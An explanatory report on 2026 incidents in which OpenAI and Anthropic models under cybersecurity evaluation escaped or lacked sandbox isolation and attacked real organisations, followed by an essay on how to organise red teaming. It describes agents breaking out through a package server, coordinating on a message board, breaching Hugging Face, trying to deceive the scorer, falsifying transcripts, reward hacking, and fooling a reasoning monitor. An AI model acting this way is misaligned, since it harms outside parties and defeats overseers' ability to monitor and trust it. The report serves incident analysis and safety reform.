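In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models taking cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the computers of real organisations. Both companies had switched off the safeguards that protect their public products, as is usual in such tests, so the isolation of the test environment was the main protection for everyone outside it. OpenAI's isolation failed after weeks of warnings that staff had seen. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for months that its test environment had lacked isolation from the start.

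### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The test at OpenAI was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The models worked as agents, with each copy carrying out a long task by itself using software tools. They could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and they got out of the sandboxes through that server.

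According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the first signs appeared in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on the server. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

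On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told the software's developer about the vulnerability. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

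Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July another alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own network. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

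Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The second failure seems more serious. OpenAI's tools raised alerts, and staff investigated them but treated each as a limited technical problem. OpenAI also writes that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified it more than a week earlier.

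The tasks made matters worse. No model had solved 198 of them (22 per cent) in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some may be impossible. These 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent trained to be persistent had a strong incentive to look for another way when it couldn't complete a task honestly. Checking that each task can be solved is a routine part of maintaining an evaluation, and here it would also have been a safety measure.

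### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR to study the agents' behaviour, together with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

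The investigators could not examine why staff had let the June run continue or restarted the tests in July, because OpenAI's own investigation and its planned reforms were outside their remit. They did find that many agents put great effort into finding ways to deceive the automatic scorer, in case it read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the answer honestly. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so an agent could have cheated and received full marks. This gap in supervision could have made the model's score wrong.

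The two August reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to tamper with the scoring.

The reports also differ in what they emphasise about the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both may be right if they describe different copies of the record, so anyone who reviews transcripts afterwards needs to know which copy they are reading.

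The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. The investigators admitted that they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

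### Anthropic's contractor and the open connection

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that all three involved test environments run with Irregular, a contractor that builds cyber evaluations.

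Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection, but it does not explain what each side had assumed. The public account of the misunderstanding is mostly Anthropic's, because Irregular told Axios only that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

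In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was online. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

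Axios corrected its article to say that Claude had not escaped, because the internet connection was open. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier, whereas Anthropic and Irregular would have found their problem by checking whether a test machine could load a public web page.

They could also have found it by watching the tests. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time, and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In April it had begun a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admitted that the drive overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

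The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, and they missed a fourth incident, which staff came across in August. It happened in January 2026, in another environment built by Irregular. SC Media reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the task but had no way to end it, and then attacked someone else's machine. The attack might not have happened if the environment had let the model stop.

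Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though less so because one Claude model was checking another.

### The incidents compared

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a different kind of incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The problem was how the model used its internet access, which AISI had given it deliberately.

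In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts named in this section do not give the answer.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, fourth incident | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 | Not stated |
| When it became public | 21 July | 30 July | September | 4 August |
| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | Irregular, with Anthropic | Irregular, with Anthropic | AISI |
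| Who checked its isolation | OpenAI, which repaired the server and restarted the tests | Neither company adequately | Neither company adequately | Internet access was deliberate |
| Who read the transcripts | Nobody in time to stop the attack | Anthropic, in the July review | Anthropic, after the July review missed them | Not stated |
| How long detection took | Nine days for OpenAI; Hugging Face was faster | Over three months for the earliest | About seven months | Not stated |
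| Who told those affected | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated |

Anthropic encouraged other developers to review their own tests. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Outside attackers had caused two security incidents at METR earlier in the year, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Testing organisations therefore have to guard against intruders as well as the models they test.

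### Operational failure or misconduct by the models?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a task. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, as the prompt had implied.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. The company now describes two faults in its models: *biased reasoning*, which is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, which is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

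The evidence comes partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after changing what it sees. In these reruns, Mythos 5 treated the results of its actions as signs of a real system only 1 per cent of the time, while other copies of the model, shown the same results without the rest of the conversation, judged 79 per cent of them to be real. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm from 10 to 17 per cent, but did not meaningfully change what it did. When the researchers told it directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the attack.

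That last result gives some support to both explanations. A model that ignores strong hints and responds only to an explicit statement is not being careful. But the explicit statement in Anthropic's prompt was false, and a correct one might have prevented the incident.

The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the matching name as permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. But the model kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

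Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which in this case was true, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30 per cent figure is.

OpenAI is less hesitant about its own models and calls their actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. During training, some of them were rewarded for solutions they reached by cheating or by probing parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and both behaviours became more common as training went on. But in preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products, which suggests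 that the test set-up strongly affected their behaviour.

How a company manages training also affects how its models behave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave as much. Such environments had been getting into Anthropic's real training runs. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff underestimated the June alert. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, but has not found a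 definite cause.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, regardless of how the models were inclined to behave. That is less certain for OpenAI, where the agents broke through the isolation twice. Better configuration would have helped there too, but a company can't count on finding every weakness before a capable model does.

METR may be able to settle some of these questions. In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. The Indian Express notes that METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic was a separate project. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by the end of November, so the detailed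 public assessment of the models' conduct is still Anthropic's own.

### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. But on 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations anywhere in the company.

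OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had mostly covered internal coding work, to training and evaluations. Its most important reform is that, after an urgent alert from the monitor, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can justify continuing by showing within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system and approve a restart.

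OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but staff had received alerts before and let the tests continue or restart. The benefit will depend on whether people follow the 30-minute rule when a pause would delay an important model.

Anthropic added a classifier that watches its internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

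- Keep the environment offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, so that staff can find weaknesses first.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

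The third rule addresses a pattern in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude started looking elsewhere after it failed to reach its intended target or lost access to it. The fourth rule would have removed the false statement about internet access.

Anthropic has since published some evidence that clear rules help. Its Siren evaluation, released on 24 November, gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the models left the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the prompt described it and set out six rules. Giving them a tool for reporting weaknesses to the people in charge reduced escapes by 7 to 33 percentage points. But even with the rules, Mythos 5 left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, so a contractor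 could not rely on instructions alone.

The newer models again did much better than Mythos 5 and were more likely to suspect a test. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that the situation was simulated. A company that replaces human reviewers with such a monitor could therefore miss one of the cases it most needs to find.

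### What had resumed

Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations was short. By 31 August it had restarted both its own evaluations and those run by outside partners under the new rules. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved classifier.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published five days earlier, ExploitGym was still disabled. The company was deciding separately whether to restart each type of work with the affected models, and did not automatically approve even lower-risk cyber evaluations. Some cybersecurity testing continued, as OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in August and released the model in September.

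By November Anthropic was running large sandbox tests again, including Siren. It is unclear whether OpenAI had brought back ExploitGym by December, or whether Anthropic had cleared the last of its paused training environments.

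## Should adversarial testing be treated as internal research and development?

People who call adversarial testing "research and development" may mean that its methods are unsettled, that testers should work in the organisation that builds the models, or that their findings should feed into training and products. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, university researchers study models they did not build, and a company could have testers work alongside its engineers but run the same checklist every month.

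The methods are unsettled. Testers looking for new dangers gain a lot from working beside the developers, but this arrangement is harder to defend when the same testers judge whether a model is ready for release. Using findings in training can make a model safer, but only findings kept out of training remain useful as tests.

### How much of the work is research

Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. In 20 of them, people wrote and judged the attacks by hand, and in 42 an AI system did part of that work. Another 14 used a procedure that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 attacked a particular part of the system, such as its training data or its handling of less common languages. In some papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data or had enough computing power to search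 for attacks. The field therefore has no standard procedure that a testing department could adopt.

The same researchers examined six red-teaming exercises, two at Anthropic and one each at Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and the hacker conference DEF CON. In every one, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some of Microsoft's early work was research in the ordinary sense, with open-ended experiments to understand what the base model could do. Since that 2024 survey, companies have standardised many tests. But models have also begun to recognise tests and cheat on them, and there is no agreed method for dealing with either problem.

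Other parts of adversarial testing are routine checks rather than research. Someone has to check that a sandbox is really offline, that every task has a solution, and that previously fixed jailbreaks have not started working again. This work earns little recognition, so a team of researchers may neglect it in favour of more interesting problems.

The published literature suggests that researchers' choice of subject can be lopsided. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private information or writing phishing messages. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think this imbalance draws attention away from harms that are unacceptable in any context. Their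 count doesn't show how company red teams divide their time, but researchers who can choose their own subjects inside a company may well develop the same imbalance.

The 2026 incidents show how much a dull check can matter, since Anthropic and its contractor failed to notice for months that their test machines could reach the internet. But there is no evidence that research distracted anyone from checking. Checking may have been nobody's job. A defender of the research model could also point out that researchers tend to automate whatever bores them, and that an automatic check before every test is more reliable than a tired person with a checklist. This is a good reply if someone is responsible for making sure the automatic check still works.

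Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that testers should pay more attention to routine work. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Like Majumdar and colleagues, they object that most AI red teaming examines only the finished model, and they add that red teams in other fields often uncover gaps in the organisation itself. They cite research on how normal working practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. OpenAI's on-call staff were following something like a normal practice when they let a suspicious test run continue in June 2026. No prompt could have exposed that weakness. To find it, a red team would have had to study its own colleagues and managers, which is awkward for people who report to those managers.

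### Working beside the developers

Mark Chen gave two reasons for OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that the faster schedule had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he said that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

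The second reason is more persuasive. A tester who helps plan a model's training might persuade the developers to leave a set of dangerous laboratory protocols out of the training data, so that there is less to filter later. If the tester first sees the model two weeks before launch, they can still ask for a filter or a delay, but it is too late to change what the model was trained on.

Constantin, writing for The Next Web (TNW), makes a related case for moving specialists out of a central risk team. Such a team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them, and the people who write its assessments are not the ones closest to the models. Biology and cybersecurity specialists who sit in the teams that build the systems do their analysis alongside the engineering. Constantin adds that many security organisations have made the same change for this reason.

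Testers who work inside research get easier access and quicker repairs, and these benefits also matter more as companies speed up. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledged in it that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Waiting for a formal handover would leave even less time for that work. But a company that might run short of time also needs someone who can insist on taking more, and that is hard for people who depend on the research schedule.

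The main criticism that TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports is that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

Separate teams at OpenAI have not lasted long, however. In 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About two weeks later, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm rather than keep them separate. OpenAI has since closed two more safety teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024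 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

None of these was mainly a red team, but their history weakens the assumption that a separate team is strong. A company's leaders can close a separate team as easily as they can overrule an integrated one. The team stays independent only as long as those leaders find it useful, unless it answers to someone they don't control.

### Conflicts of interest and the power to stop a release

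Feffer and colleagues expect an internal team to be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with its own interests. External testers may be more willing to recommend it but often have no power to block the release. Testers found problematic or risky behaviour in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, but none of the organisations decided against releasing the model.

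Six exercises can't establish much, especially since Feffer and colleagues could study only what the organisations had made public. Fixing a problem may also have been a better response than withholding the model. Companies have held models back since that study, so the claim that they never stop for safety reasons is out of date. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. That delay may have had little to do with red teaming, since the concern could have been that someone would steal the model.

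A conflict of interest usually affects when testers stop looking, how severe they call a finding, and whether they ask for another week, rather than leading them to hide a catastrophe. Suppose a red teamer has found two ways around a new filter and suspects there is a third. The launch is on Monday, and the head of research, who has promised it to the board, will also decide on the tester's promotion. The tester can stop there and report the two weaknesses, both already fixed, without writing anything false.

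The conflict is particularly awkward in tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that rivals will beat it if it doesn't. If he is right, a high score that should worry the testers is also good news for the business. Researchers who measure this ability are partly measuring their own department's progress. They could just as easily exaggerate the result out of enthusiasm as play it down out of caution about regulation, so it is hard to know which way to correct for the bias.

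Anthropic also has a financial incentive to test thoroughly. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's S-1 that it may discover some abilities only after deployment and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". This incentive is strongest for failures that customers will notice, such as a model deleting their files, and much weaker when the harm falls on strangers and nobody can trace it to the model.

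Outside testers also have conflicts of interest, since they depend on the company for contracts or access. The best argument for internal testers is that influence over engineers matters more than freedom from such conflicts. Engineers may listen to a colleague they trust when they would only argue with a stranger.

To judge whether OpenAI's testers still have that influence, Constantin suggests watching whether OpenAI or somebody else reveals the pause the next time something should stop a model. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but the public learned from the Wall Street Journal that the company had shelved Astra's successor.

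### What gets published

A company that treats testing as research decides which results to publish, as any research department does. The organisers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. The reports often left out details of the fixes, and there was no standard way to report whether a fix had helped, so readers often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problem.

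None of the reports gave the full cost. Two mentioned six or seven months of continuing tests before release, and crowdworkers typically spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Companies could publish their costs fairly safely, and without them a university or a small non-profit can't work out whether it could afford a comparable test. If the costs are very large, perhaps only the companies can do this testing.

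There are better reasons for keeping the attacks themselves private. Publishing everything could help criminals and overwhelm readers with material they can't use. Openness may also change what testers write down. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Wood and Duggan, who insist that red teaming "is not an audit" because people may share less about their vulnerabilities if they think they are being audited. An engineer who knows that a journalist will read the notes might not mention a half-formed worry about the login system.

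That is a good reason to protect working notes, but not to withhold the cost of the testing, the results of the fixes or a list of the risks that nobody examined. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name significant areas the team knowingly left out. A customer who wants to use a model in a pharmacy needs to know if nobody tested it on questions about medicines.

The intended audience also affects how a company describes its risks. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its S-1, in order to sound more like an ordinary company. According to CBS News, nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages are about risks, and it mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misaligned models mostly as a mundane problem.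 Testers who don't want their findings softened for investors would need some say in how the company presents them.

### Who pays for the tests

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists Anthropic's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Research and development consists mostly of computing for training, for research into new models, and for Anthropic's own use of Claude. The computing for internal red teaming therefore probably counts as research and development, although the company could record some product testers' salaries under another category.

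Whether a company counts adversarial testing as research and development has little to do with the testers' independence. A company could fund a fully independent testing unit from its research budget, or a weak one from a budget named "safety". Who decides how much computing power the testers get matters more. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not disclose how it divides this between training, research and serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use.

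Anthropic also says that customers want more computing power than it has. The company could therefore have sold the computing time that a red team uses, or spent it on training. Testers within the research organisation may get a share more easily because they can ask the person who allocates it, but they may also be the first to lose their share when a training run falls behind. OpenAI tried to protect a safety budget by promising the Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power, but it closed the team the following year.

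### Training on one's own tests

Red-team findings are more useful when a developer uses them to fix the model. Some of the organisations that Feffer and colleagues studied proposed going further and training a model and its automated attacker together, so that each improves in response to the other. But once a developer has trained a model on a prompt, that prompt is no longer much use as a test.

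Suppose a red team has written 500 adversarial prompts (the numbers here are invented). The current model fails on 150 of them, or 30 per cent. The company picks 400 prompts at random, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model on the pairs. It holds out the other 100 for testing. Later, a new team that has never seen the original prompts writes 100 of its own.

| Prompts | Old model fails | Retrained model fails |
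|---|---|---|
| 400 used in training | 120 (30%) | 4 (1%) |
| 100 held out | 30 (30%) | 8 (8%) |
| 100 from the new team | 30 (30%) | 21 (21%) |

The failure rate on the training prompts has dropped from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, which mostly shows that the model has retained its training. The failure rate on the held-out prompts is 8 per cent, but there are only 100 of them, so the true rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent.

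Even the 8 per cent figure makes the model look better than it is. If the 500 prompts are versions of only 25 tricks, a random split lets the model train on every trick in the test. Holding out whole tricks, as with the tutoring chatbot, would help, but the same people invented all the tricks and probably share some habits. The new team's prompts don't have that problem, and the retrained model improved by only 9 percentage points on them, instead of 22.

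The red team also found its prompts by attacking the old model. Retraining can create new weaknesses, which prompts written beforehand will expose only by luck. For instance, a model that has learned to refuse direct questions about poisons might become more willing to discuss them in a story.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the company trains ten versions of the model, each with a true failure rate of 8 per cent, and releases the one that does best on the 100 held-out prompts. If the versions' results vary independently, the winner will fail on about four prompts on average. The company would then report a failure rate of about 4 per cent, although the model's true rate is 8 per cent, the same as the other nine.

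The grader can cause a similar error. If it misclassifies polite but dangerous answers as refusals, and the company also uses it to reward the model during training, the model may learn to give such answers. The same grader will then pass them in the held-out test. Feffer and colleagues note that developers train classifiers to detect offensive replies on existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offence.

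When held-out prompts reveal a serious weakness, the company has to fix it, even though those prompts can then no longer serve as a held-out test. It then needs new adversarial techniques, and the research team is the most likely source. Release testers should get some of these before the people who train the model do, and should keep them secret until the release decision. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they kept Petri out of their agents' search for repairs.

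### Red-team work as a product

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, the freely available code that many companies build into their own products. A product team could easily have built this service. It shows that a red team's findings can lead to something useful, but also that the team's work can move far from testing.

The service has an advantage over most benchmarks as a test of ability, because the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported, and the software's maintainers can check whether the flaw is real. A list of confirmed flaws is therefore strong evidence that Claude can find real flaws. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, but it could persuade an executive who distrusts high scores on public tests.

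The Frontier Red Team's service also gives outsiders something in return, because the maintainers get a chance to repair their software before someone attacks it. Singh and colleagues ask whether red teaming treats the public as "an object being secured, or a resource being used". At the events they observed, members of the public learned something about how AI systems fail, but could test only systems that companies had already built.

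But a service needs people to check reports, answer maintainers and keep the software working, and an engineer who does this all week can't test the next model. Running a service also changes the red team's measure of success from learning the truth about a model, even when it is disappointing or frightening, to finding more flaws. The team may come to want a model that is as good as possible at hacking, and to resist restrictions that would make its service worse.

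The service also covers only one kind of danger. The company may keep learning about cybersecurity while its knowledge of biology falls behind, because no similar service makes biology testing equally popular. A company can avoid much of this by moving a tool to a product or security team once it works, as software firms do with other research prototypes. The red team would lose some of the credit, but it could go back to looking for problems.

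### A divided arrangement

A company can divide adversarial testing among three groups to keep the benefits of research without having people judge their own work. Researchers who work with the model's developers look for new dangers and build the tests. A separate team decides what to test before a release, runs the tests on the final version, and reports to someone outside research. Outsiders then check the work of both groups.

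| Work | Who does it | Whom they answer to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and new methods | Researchers beside the developers | Head of research | The company may keep findings private |
| Release testing | A separate team with its own unseen prompts | The board, or an executive outside research | Needs more specialists, who know less about the model |
| Assurance | Outside evaluators | Their own organisation | Takes time and exposes company secrets |

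Feffer and colleagues propose part of this: a hybrid of internal and external teams, and a way to disclose what the teams recommended and what the company did about it. They do not propose a separate internal team for release testing. That idea is a response to the problems of promotion and reused tests described above. They also cite a survey of staff at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that such companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models, although it is easier to agree to this than to agree to do what those teams recommend.

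In practice, a researcher who found that a model could detect flaws in hospital software would build tasks to measure this ability, then give some to the engineers for repairs and others only to the release team. Before testing, the release team would write down what result would make it recommend a delay. In their checklist, Feffer and colleagues similarly ask for the threshold of acceptable risk in advance and ask who will be responsible for the fix afterwards. If executives overruled the release team, the outside evaluators would know and could say so publicly.

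The arrangement depends on whom the release team answers to, and a board committee is an obvious choice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Directors who supported a costly delay would therefore have some legal basis for doing so.

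However, once the company has sold shares to the public, the founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A committee of people like the trustees could protect a tester from a manager, but it would need its own technical staff to judge whether the tester was right.

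The most immediate problem with separating release testing from research is staffing. If a third of the Frontier Red Team's 15 or so researchers moved to release testing and divided biology, cybersecurity and autonomy between them, at least one subject would have a single tester, and it might go untested if that person were ill in the week of the launch. Anthropic could hire more testers, but not many people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The release testers might also stay so close to their former colleagues in research, and work in such similar ways, that they would have little independence in practice.

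Speed is another difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart. A release team that needed two weeks to test each model would have had only one week in between to write new tests. If it tested less thoroughly to keep up, the company would pay for a second team and still face much the same pressure as before. Otherwise, the developers would have to wait.

Separation can also make researchers less careful. A team that knows somebody else will test the model later may stop feeling responsible for it, and the release team may assume that the researchers have already checked for problems. Each handover also loses information, because written reports seldom include a researcher's suspicion that the model behaved strangely. Regular staff exchanges would help, but they would make the teams somewhat less independent.

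Singh and colleagues would probably object that this arrangement brings outsiders in too late. They want the public to help shape systems during development, but here outsiders check work on a model that already exists, when changing its basic design is most expensive. Outsiders could get involved earlier, without access to the model's code, by reviewing the threat models before training starts. They might notice that a list of possible victims left out the people most likely to suffer.

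Smaller developers may not be able to afford three groups of testers, but they could still copy the cheapest part by having someone outside the training team write some of the prompts and keep them secret until the model is finished.
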